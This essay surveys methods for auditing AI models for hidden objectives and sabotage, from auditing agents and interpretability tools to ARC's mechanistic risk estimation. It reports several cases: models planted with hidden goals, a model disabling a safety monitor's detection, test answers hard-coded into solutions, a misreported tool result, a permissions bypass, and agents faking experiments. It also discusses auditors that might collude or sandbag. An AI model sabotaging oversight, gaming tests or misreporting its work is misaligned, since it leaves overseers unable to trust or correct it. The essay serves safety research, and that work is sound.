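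Bricken and colleagues call interpretability tools and a search of the training data key to winning, but the two were hard to separate. The agents succeeded when their interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, had been trained on data that included the invented documents, and failed when it hadn't. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data for those documents.

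Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to settle this in May 2026 by training a sparse autoencoder and a verbalizer, which describes activations in words, on general text only. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find the objective using only the verbalizer and conversation, without searching any training data. No earlier tool had reliably allowed this. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one containing chocolate, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

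This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal something conversation doesn't, but it has limits. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it already contained some information about the fictional paper. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier layer. The descriptions also didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits. When agents could search the data from the first stage of training, they found the invented documents almost immediately, and the descriptions were nearly a distraction.

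### When a useful tool does not help the agent

A test with one planted objective is a narrow basis for choosing auditing tools. AuditBench has 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Four models share each behaviour but differ in how they learned it and in how researchers trained them not to disclose it.

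Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor and ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. This standard is generous, because an agent with nine wrong guesses and one right one still counted as successful.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
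|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue, written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the target write the user's next message, written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the models' internals. Five tools that read or alter internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools made the agent slightly worse than conversation alone. A real model that hid something competently would presumably be more like the models with the stronger training.

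Tools that read a model's internals helped the agent find some behaviours. In one of the easier models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that only vary the prompts.

The researchers had also tested the tools on their own, by having a model judge whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. A tool could do well on this test and still not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the target raw text to continue, it never did. The version in which a second model writes the text works much better because it doesn't depend on the agent's initiative.

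Other tools misled the agent. Models altered to be more honest often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating. In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

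Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as more capable agents use the tools better, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) shows that a stronger auditor is not always enough. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error caused by misleading names in the code. For each one, they edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses, and measured whether the behaviour changed. Then they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the results from the original transcript, with or without one of three tools for reading activations.

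None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two target models, with predictors from three families, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were already visible in the transcript. They almost never indicated that one had caused the other. Most of these behaviours were fairly simple, so the tools could still be more useful for something like planned deception, but relying on them for that would require separate evidence.

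### Three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

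The researcher identified all five models correctly, but the automated part of the audit clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It detected sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in the averages and the overall report because even the harmless models behaved erratically. Averaging had similarly caused one of Google DeepMind's probes to miss attacks.

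The researcher mostly contributed a closer look at the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model asked to repair a safety monitor had made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. A person can recognize this as sabotage without knowing anything about the model's internals, and a program could at least send the worst transcripts to a second AI reviewer. In another transcript, the model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A sabotaging model trained to conceal its aims would probably have made fewer such statements.

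### What people read in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, during the audit for the model's system card. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several of the findings, which rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Who or what read the internals | What the conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training data made the model answer in the wrong language | Researchers read descriptions of activations | The faulty examples, which they later found |
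| The model did not plan to deceive when it misreported a tool's result | Researchers read descriptions and a diagram of active features | Their account of the model's reasoning |
| The model sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it | A grading model read descriptions, after researchers had noticed the pattern | Measured changes when a test became more or less realistic |
| Weakening the model's representation of being tested reduced signs of suspicion | A program altered the activations | Rates measured on several evaluations |

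The second finding is the clearest example of human reading. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for the answer to a sum and told it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

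They also used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This is more direct evidence for the first part of the account, that the model had worked out its own answer, than for the second, that the model was not planning to deceive.

Suppose the developer released the model partly because of this finding. Under the five-step test, the decision is the release, and the claim is that the model doesn't deliberately mislead users about its tools. People had to follow the model's reasoning to choose the transcript, read the descriptions, decide which words referred to deception, and interpret their order. A model that planned deception with concepts nobody shares could produce the same descriptions, and the claim would lose its support. The human effort also grows with the number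 of strange behaviours that need explaining. This use of interpretability therefore breaks the requirement.

The developer could measure how often the model misreports a rigged tool and refuse to release the model above some rate, whatever the reason for the misreporting. This would be compatible with aligning AI without relying on human understanding of it, and so would repairing the language fault.

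The measurements of suspicion are closer to the borderline between compatible and incompatible uses. The grading model checked descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript, and its verdicts agreed with two researchers' on 97 per cent of a sample of 186 descriptions. That agreement measures how well the grading model recognises a mention of testing, but not how often the description matches what Opus 4.6 believes. The rate of detected suspicion also moved in the expected direction when researchers changed the prompts or the activations, which is better evidence. Nobody has to follow the model's reasoning to use that result, so it is compatible. But the measure can be very inaccurate, and in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly.

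None of this shows how much weight Anthropic gave each finding, and it used several other kinds of evidence for later models. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic based its overall figure for misaligned behaviour on an automated assessment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists training monitoring, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing alongside interpretability for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling model, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, audits based on conversation are less trustworthy, which gives developers more reason to look at internals.

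Claims about what a model knows need particular care. The system card for Mythos 5 reports, based on interpretability, that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. A developer can act on this warning without breaking the requirement. Karvonen and colleagues cite a recent system card which says that a model that bypassed its permissions "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". That is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them had it considered this illegitimate. They conclude that such causal claims are only suggestive until somebody tests them by changing the prompt or the activations, which is often hard to do cleanly.

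### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Developers can also let other organisations examine their models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after the main training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

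Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), one of the four claims Apollo will examine is that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. If "detectable" means that a person reading the reasoning would understand it, the claim depends on human understanding. Tests showing that a monitor catches planted attempts could support the claim without requiring a person to understand the reasoning.

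The assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

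Human assessors also rely on AI agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents because they had so much material. They said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. Human review doesn't add much safety if the reviewers can't tell which reports are wrong.

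### Whether auditing only moves the problem

A developer who releases a model because an auditing agent found nothing wrong is trusting the agent to have searched properly and reported honestly. But the agent is also an AI model, trained by similar methods. If nobody could tell whether the target was aligned, it isn't clear how anybody could tell whether the auditor was. Reading the auditor's reasoning would depend on human understanding again, and using another agent to audit it would raise the same question about that agent.

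The worry is practical at Anthropic, where existing Claude models help assess new ones. Treutlein and colleagues consider whether a current model might sabotage the development of its successor. An auditor with that aim could stop looking too soon, without having to invent any findings.

One reply is to use a weaker auditor that developers trust because it can't successfully deceive them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* explains that a weak model checking a stronger one's code may miss a vulnerability, and that the stronger model may deliberately make it hard to find. Access to internals could help the weak model, because activations reflect the stronger model's own reasoning and are difficult for it to control. But a detector trained on artificial examples may fail on the stronger model's real behavior.

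The experiments so far provide little evidence about weak auditors. Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than the version of Haiku 3.5 that it audited, and AuditBench likewise used a newer model to investigate altered versions of Llama 3.3. Success with an older model doesn't show that an auditor can audit a model more capable than itself.

Developers might instead build a chain in which a trusted model audits a slightly stronger one, which then audits the next. Even if each audit had a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten audits in a chain of ten would be right only about 60 per cent of the time. People could test each auditor on models with planted faults, but the final auditor would still have to audit a model more capable than any in which people had been able to plant and check faults.

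Another option is to use several separate auditors. If two auditors each miss 20 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, only 4 per cent of faults will get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. Models trained on similar data may well share blind spots, and the modest gain from pooling in the hidden-objective game shows that extra runs of one agent are a poor substitute for independent auditors. Auditors might also collude. Using models from different developers makes this harder, and giving them different evidence, such as transcripts for one and activations for another, might reduce shared mistakes. There may still be faults that none of them can detect.

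If an auditor may be dishonest, the most useful response is to ask it for claims that others can test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes between judging work directly and judging the process that produced it. He is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. If an auditor blames faulty training data, the developer can search for that data. If it reports that a phrase in the prompt triggers sabotage, another program can remove the phrase and run the model again. The auditor's motives then matter much less, because a dishonest agent that finds a real fault is still useful.

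Testing also catches some invented evidence. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) demonstrates a system that checks AI agents' research by rerunning their experiments and trying to extend the findings. Some agents claimed to have removed part of a network to see what changed, but their code showed they hadn't. A program can detect this mismatch without understanding the network.

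An auditor's report that there is nothing to find is much harder to test than a report of a specific fault. Repeating the auditor's experiments shows that it did what it said, but not that it looked in the right places. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI, one that works secretly to gain power, might withhold good research as well as sabotage it, and people who can recognise good work won't necessarily know that something better is missing. A record of finding planted faults helps, provided the auditor can't tell those tests from a real audit and the faults resemble real ones.

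Every auditor has to be trusted, as the objection says, so an agent's clean report can't serve as a worst-case guarantee. The objection is less persuasive as a reason not to use auditing agents at all, because an auditor may be easier to trust than the model it audits. It can have a narrow task, no power to act outside its tools, and thousands of practice cases with known answers. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about alignment research in general. He argues that safely getting expert-level work from an AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that people can continue to supervise the work. Auditing agents can therefore considerably improve the odds with the next model, especially when they find something, but meeting ARC's worst-case standard still requires a reason to believe an auditor that finds nothing.

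## Explanations written for an algorithm instead of a person

A developer who relies on an auditing agent needs a reason to believe it when it finds no problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to provide one by calculating an estimate of how often a network would do something catastrophic. Its researchers want to produce a mechanistic explanation of the network, which is a formal account of its structure, and give it to an algorithm that makes the estimate. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, which wouldn't matter because only the algorithm has to use it.

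### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The plan starts with a catastrophe detector, C, which returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. A developer might build one from existing AI models that investigate each output slowly and carefully. During training, one process searches for a distribution of inputs, D, on which the model M causes as many catastrophes as possible, while another adjusts M to cause fewer. Both processes need the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D, which is the probability of a catastrophe.

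Sampling, the obvious way to find this probability, fails for rare events. It involves running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes. If they occur once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly show none, just as if catastrophes were impossible. Rare failures can also become common when circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk about ARC's work, Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

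ARC illustrates the alternative with a simple case. Suppose an analysis of C shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and an analysis of M and D shows that the three conditions are independent. If each condition holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

Finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, or about 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or about three seconds in total. This estimate is rough, since a million runs would show each condition only about once, but ten times as many runs would improve it considerably and still take only half a minute.

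This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A useful explanation therefore has to capture how the parts of a network are connected. ARC's smallest example is a circuit that returns 1 only if x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are both 1 and x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are both 1. With random bits, each pair has a 1/4 chance of being both 1, so treating the pairs as independent gives 1/16. But the pairs share x<sub>2</sub>, so the correct answer is 1/8. An explanation that records the shared input lets the algorithm correct its estimate.

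Suppose a developer releases a model because the estimated probability of a catastrophe is below one in a trillion. People decide what counts as a catastrophe, which inputs to consider and how much risk to accept. They also need good reason to trust the estimator, such as a proof or a record of accurate estimates, but strange concepts in the model don't make the proof harder to follow. People never have to follow the model's reasoning, so ARC's plan is the clearest case of looking inside a model in a way that meets the requirement. Nobody has yet built such an estimator for a large trained network, so whether the plan would work is still an open question.

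A developer would learn about the model only through the numbers. ARC doesn't expect the explanation of a chess program, for example, to contain anything a person could recognise as "this program is not trying to win". The developer would ask for the program's chance of winning a particular game, and the estimate would be lower if the program wasn't trying to win.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

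ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, though it has never formally defined the term. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples, as sampling does.

An extreme case shows how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. A network takes n bits and returns a number, and a crude explanation suggests only that the average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are typical. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because the runs establish only 100 of the 2<sup>n</sup> outputs and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others. With n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

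The mechanistic estimate doesn't generalise from a hundred 1s in a row, as a person would, so it is badly wrong if the network does always return 1. ARC argues that a network can't always return 1 without a reason, and that the reason has a short explanation. Given that explanation, the estimator would also return 1. A deceptive model that behaves well only during tests would pass all hundred tests, but it couldn't exploit an estimator that doesn't generalise from the results.

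In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center extended this rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that the correlation holds in general. The aim is to break the network into pieces that are each too simple to be dangerous and cannot work together towards a bad outcome. Analysing one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception could arise from how the neurons interact.

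An estimator can still use chance to decide what to examine. In ARC's example, the task is to estimate whether numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number and −1 if it has an odd number, and the estimator estimates the average score. It may pick m numbers at random and factorise them, but it then divides their total score by 2<sup>30</sup>, whereas sampling would divide it by m. This assumes that the remaining scores average zero and are independent of the ones already checked. Mathematicians can prove the first assumption. According to the post, the second was still unproven in June 2026 but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

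Assumptions of this kind are sometimes wrong. ARC's central belief, the no-coincidence principle, is that whenever a reasonable assumption fails badly, some further structure accounts for the failure, and an explanation can include that structure.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned this belief into a conjecture with a definite standard of success, the matching sampling principle. It uses the following symbols:

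- **M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)** is the output of a network with parameters θ. The output depends on a context c and an input x, both of them random strings of bits.
- **π** is the explanation.
- **G** is the estimator.
- **ε** is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate answer and allows more time.

The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that three things are true for every ε:

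1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
2. The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of σ²(c). Here μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x) over random inputs x.
3. G is mechanistic.

Both bounds match what sampling achieves. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of σ²/N, which is ε²σ² when N = 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. For a network that returns 0 and 1 equally often, σ² is 0.25 and the typical error is 0.005. According to the principle, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same time.

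The context c prevents π from just containing the right answer for G to copy, which was possible in an early version of the principle that had no context. With a context, G has to answer a question that π was not written for. Even a context of 100 bits allows about 10<sup>30</sup> questions, far too many for π to list the answers. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c, because a particular c might encode an arbitrary program, and an explanation fixed in advance could contain nothing useful about it.

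ARC uses a hypothetical circuit to illustrate why a mechanistic estimator should be able to keep up with sampling. The circuit has 100 input bits and, on a crude analysis, ought to return 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap, which is too large to be chance. Different parts of the circuit might share inputs, in which case π can record the connection. Or it might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is then no deeper reason for the figure, but π can record that only ten bits matter, and G can check every combination.

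If G had time to check only 512 of the combinations, it would assume half of the rest were 1s and do only somewhat better than sampling. This is why the principle only requires matching sampling. But matching sampling wouldn't help with catastrophes too rare for sampling to find. ARC expects that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in every case will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The plan depends on this, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

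### Watching the training

The principle is that a good explanation exists, but an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", adds an algorithm E that builds the explanation while the training algorithm T builds the network. Both use the same random seed, so E can follow every step that T takes. E may run for at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and the estimates must be accurate on average over the seeds as well as the contexts.

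If E takes as long as T, a developer needs twice as much computation to train a model. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100 per cent and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. It is large by the standard Christiano set in 2017, when he wanted the share of resources going to alignment to fall towards zero. The constant could also be much bigger than 1, and running the estimator takes additional computation. But developers can buy more computation, and this approach doesn't require humans to understand the model.

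The estimator also has to accept the explanation without proof. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can record that this happened, but there may be no short proof of it for G to check. ARC accepts this because a solution to "train and explain" would include a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average. Requiring proof would multiply G's permitted running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

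ARC also proposes watching the training to get around obfuscation, the obstacle it raised for probes. If someone scrambled a network's weights thoroughly enough, an algorithm that analysed only the finished network would do no better than a person. But someone who watched a programmer write a program would still know how it works after it was scrambled. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights.

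How E would recognise and record structure is largely unknown. ARC's best guess is that an explanation is a kind of compression. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, but using this very short description means repeating the training. ARC suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but quicker to run than the one before. The June 2026 post calls these ideas half-baked, since ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and adds that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

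David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, then wrote a series of posts on the obstacles it faces, which ARC lists on its blog. He points out that companies often build new models by further training an old one. If nobody ran E during the original training, it is too late to do so, and the company might have to start from scratch. A regulator or customer who receives only the finished weights would have the same problem. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to scramble a network as a cryptographer would, so analysing finished weights may still work in practice, but ARC could not count on this in the worst case.

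### Results on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with networks whose weights are random. These networks have no learned structure, so an estimator can work without an explanation. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet that researchers can solve this case first and then work out how to adapt the methods to each step of training.

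By the end of 2025, ARC had mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as finding the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

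For a single neuron, we can calculate the average output without any runs. Suppose a neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average of ReLU over that distribution is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

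Later layers are harder, because the numbers that come out of ReLU no longer follow a normal distribution and neurons that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues keep track of this with cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and those of higher order measure departures from a normal distribution. The estimator works through the network as follows:

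1. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each set of weights, it calculates how the weights change the cumulants.
3. At each activation function, it replaces the function with an approximation built from polynomials and uses this to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, it returns the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

The estimator omits most cumulants above some order K. For a network of fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup> as the width n, the number of neurons in each layer, grows. Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error ε, the best version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. Their method is therefore faster than sampling when the network is wide enough.

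Their experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256 and with equal computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. More width should restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks. The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. In practice, minor operations take up most of the running time, though Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix this.

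The results on rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it returned 1 only when its input was above 3, and estimated how often this happened in networks with four hidden layers. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method's relative error was under 30 per cent for events as rare as one in 570,000. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly as low as one in 57 million. Estimating from 5,695 samples is less accurate than guessing zero for events much rarer than one in 5,695.

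These were still random networks. Hilton reported that on small language models with one to four layers, methods using the model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. But Matolcsi notes that ARC's method lost to importance sampling, which tries more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for this in the estimate.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, without running either on any examples. The smaller network learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the estimator's guarantees apply to random networks, and each training step makes the smaller network less random.

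To get help with deeper networks, ARC launched a public contest with the competition company AIcrowd in May 2026. Entrants wrote programs to estimate the average outputs of random networks. At first, the networks had eight layers and a width of 256, and each program could use enough computation to run each network on roughly 32,000 inputs. A participant, jamesrahenry, describes networks of 32 layers and more than $150,000 in prizes over the contest's two main phases. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

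Individual entries suggest that sampling is not easy to replace. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a carefully chosen set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's reference for ordinary sampling. This is a cleverer way of choosing examples, but the inputs are the same for every network and do not depend on its structure. For the second phase, which had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combined a mechanistic estimate with a sampled one, weighted three to one, and the mixture did better than either. These scores were on public test networks, while the prizes were to be based on unseen ones. The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 October, but ARC had not posted about them on its blog by 12 November.

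### Small trained networks

Trained networks are much harder to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Explaining one of these networks, in ARC's sense, means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

ARC judges such an explanation partly by comparing it with sampling and partly by what it calls surprise accounting. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a coin toss. Someone who watches a network choose correctly between two options 1,000 times, with no idea why, has 1,000 bits of surprise to account for. An explanation should remove most of that surprise, but it may rely on surprising facts of its own, and those count too. The total is

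surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is known

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

The smallest network that *AlgZoo* works through has 10 parameters. It finds the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. Its output follows a different simple formula in each of several regions, and ARC's researchers checked each region separately.

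| What the researchers checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in 4 regions | 4 bits |
| That two coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>), in 2 regions | 22 bits |
| What remains afterwards | about 0 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

Training probably had to make those last coefficients almost equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network. Finding the error rate also took only a few calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

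Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters, which finds the second largest of three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Their method roughly matched sampling, and they believe they more or less fully understand the network. The next network they studied in depth has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out what several of its neurons do, including some that track the largest number so far. They also used the same idea to build a network by hand that has more neurons and is 99 per cent accurate. But they couldn't use what they knew to make a good estimate of the original network's accuracy.

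This is a stricter standard than most interpretability research uses. The hand-built network would count as considerable progress by Christiano's test for the curve detectors, which required a replacement to perform as well as the original. But it doesn't meet the stricter standard, because it doesn't explain the trained network's errors or most of its neurons.

People did most of this analysis by hand, using fairly traditional methods that ARC regards as a warm-up for an algorithm. So there is still no good demonstration, even on a tiny fully trained network, that an automatically produced explanation can give better estimates than sampling. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but did not have a complete solution. A trillion-parameter model is more than two billion times as large as the 432-parameter one.

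### Real data

The networks above take random numbers as input, and a mathematician can describe those exactly. But a developer wants to know what a model will do with real requests. No formula describes those requests, so an estimator would have to learn about them from examples, which seems to break the rule against generalising from samples.

ARC responds by treating the model and the world differently. Gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world in that way. The estimator can therefore learn the distribution of requests from examples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The estimator uses the examples to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output for that distribution. As of June 2026,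 ARC had spent very little time on this problem but thought it could now break the work into definite technical questions.

Matolcsi argues that real data causes a deeper problem, because a trained model contains facts that nothing inside it can explain. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the network has to treat this as a brute fact. But treating "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact could hide a model that behaves well only to gain power. Researchers therefore have to find a rule for which facts an explanation can leave unexplained.

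ARC proposes scoring explanations with a loss function, so that the search spends its limited computation on whatever is most worth explaining. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't connected the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately, but searching for it could waste an enormous amount of computation rediscovering physics that the model never learned.

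One reply is that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and in doing so it settles well enough which facts a language model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, with no one specifying these choices in advance. If the search for an explanation ran in parallel with training, it might inherit the same choices. However, training only has to make the model perform well, while the search would also have to uncover scheming reliably, even where that explained very little of the model's performance. An ARC researcher who answered Matolcsi's posts accepted that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts, but expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had explanations to work with.

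Some dangerous inputs are also impossible to produce in advance. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any ordinary distribution of test inputs would give those factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be close to zero. ARC would need a way to describe inputs that nobody can generate, and Matolcsi knew of no solution.

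### Outputs that only look safe

Even an accurate estimate is limited by the quality of the catastrophe detector. If the model is more capable than the detector, it may find catastrophic actions that the detector classifies as safe, and the estimated probability will then be low because the detector missed them. The same problem arises in the SmartVault, where a plan passes because its results look good.

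The Alignment Research Center's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces with the example of the diamond in the vault. In training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, and an explanation of the predictor would capture this. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predicted picture is the same, but a different mechanism produces it. An algorithm could detect that the usual explanation no longer applies and raise an alarm, without anyone having to understand either mechanism.

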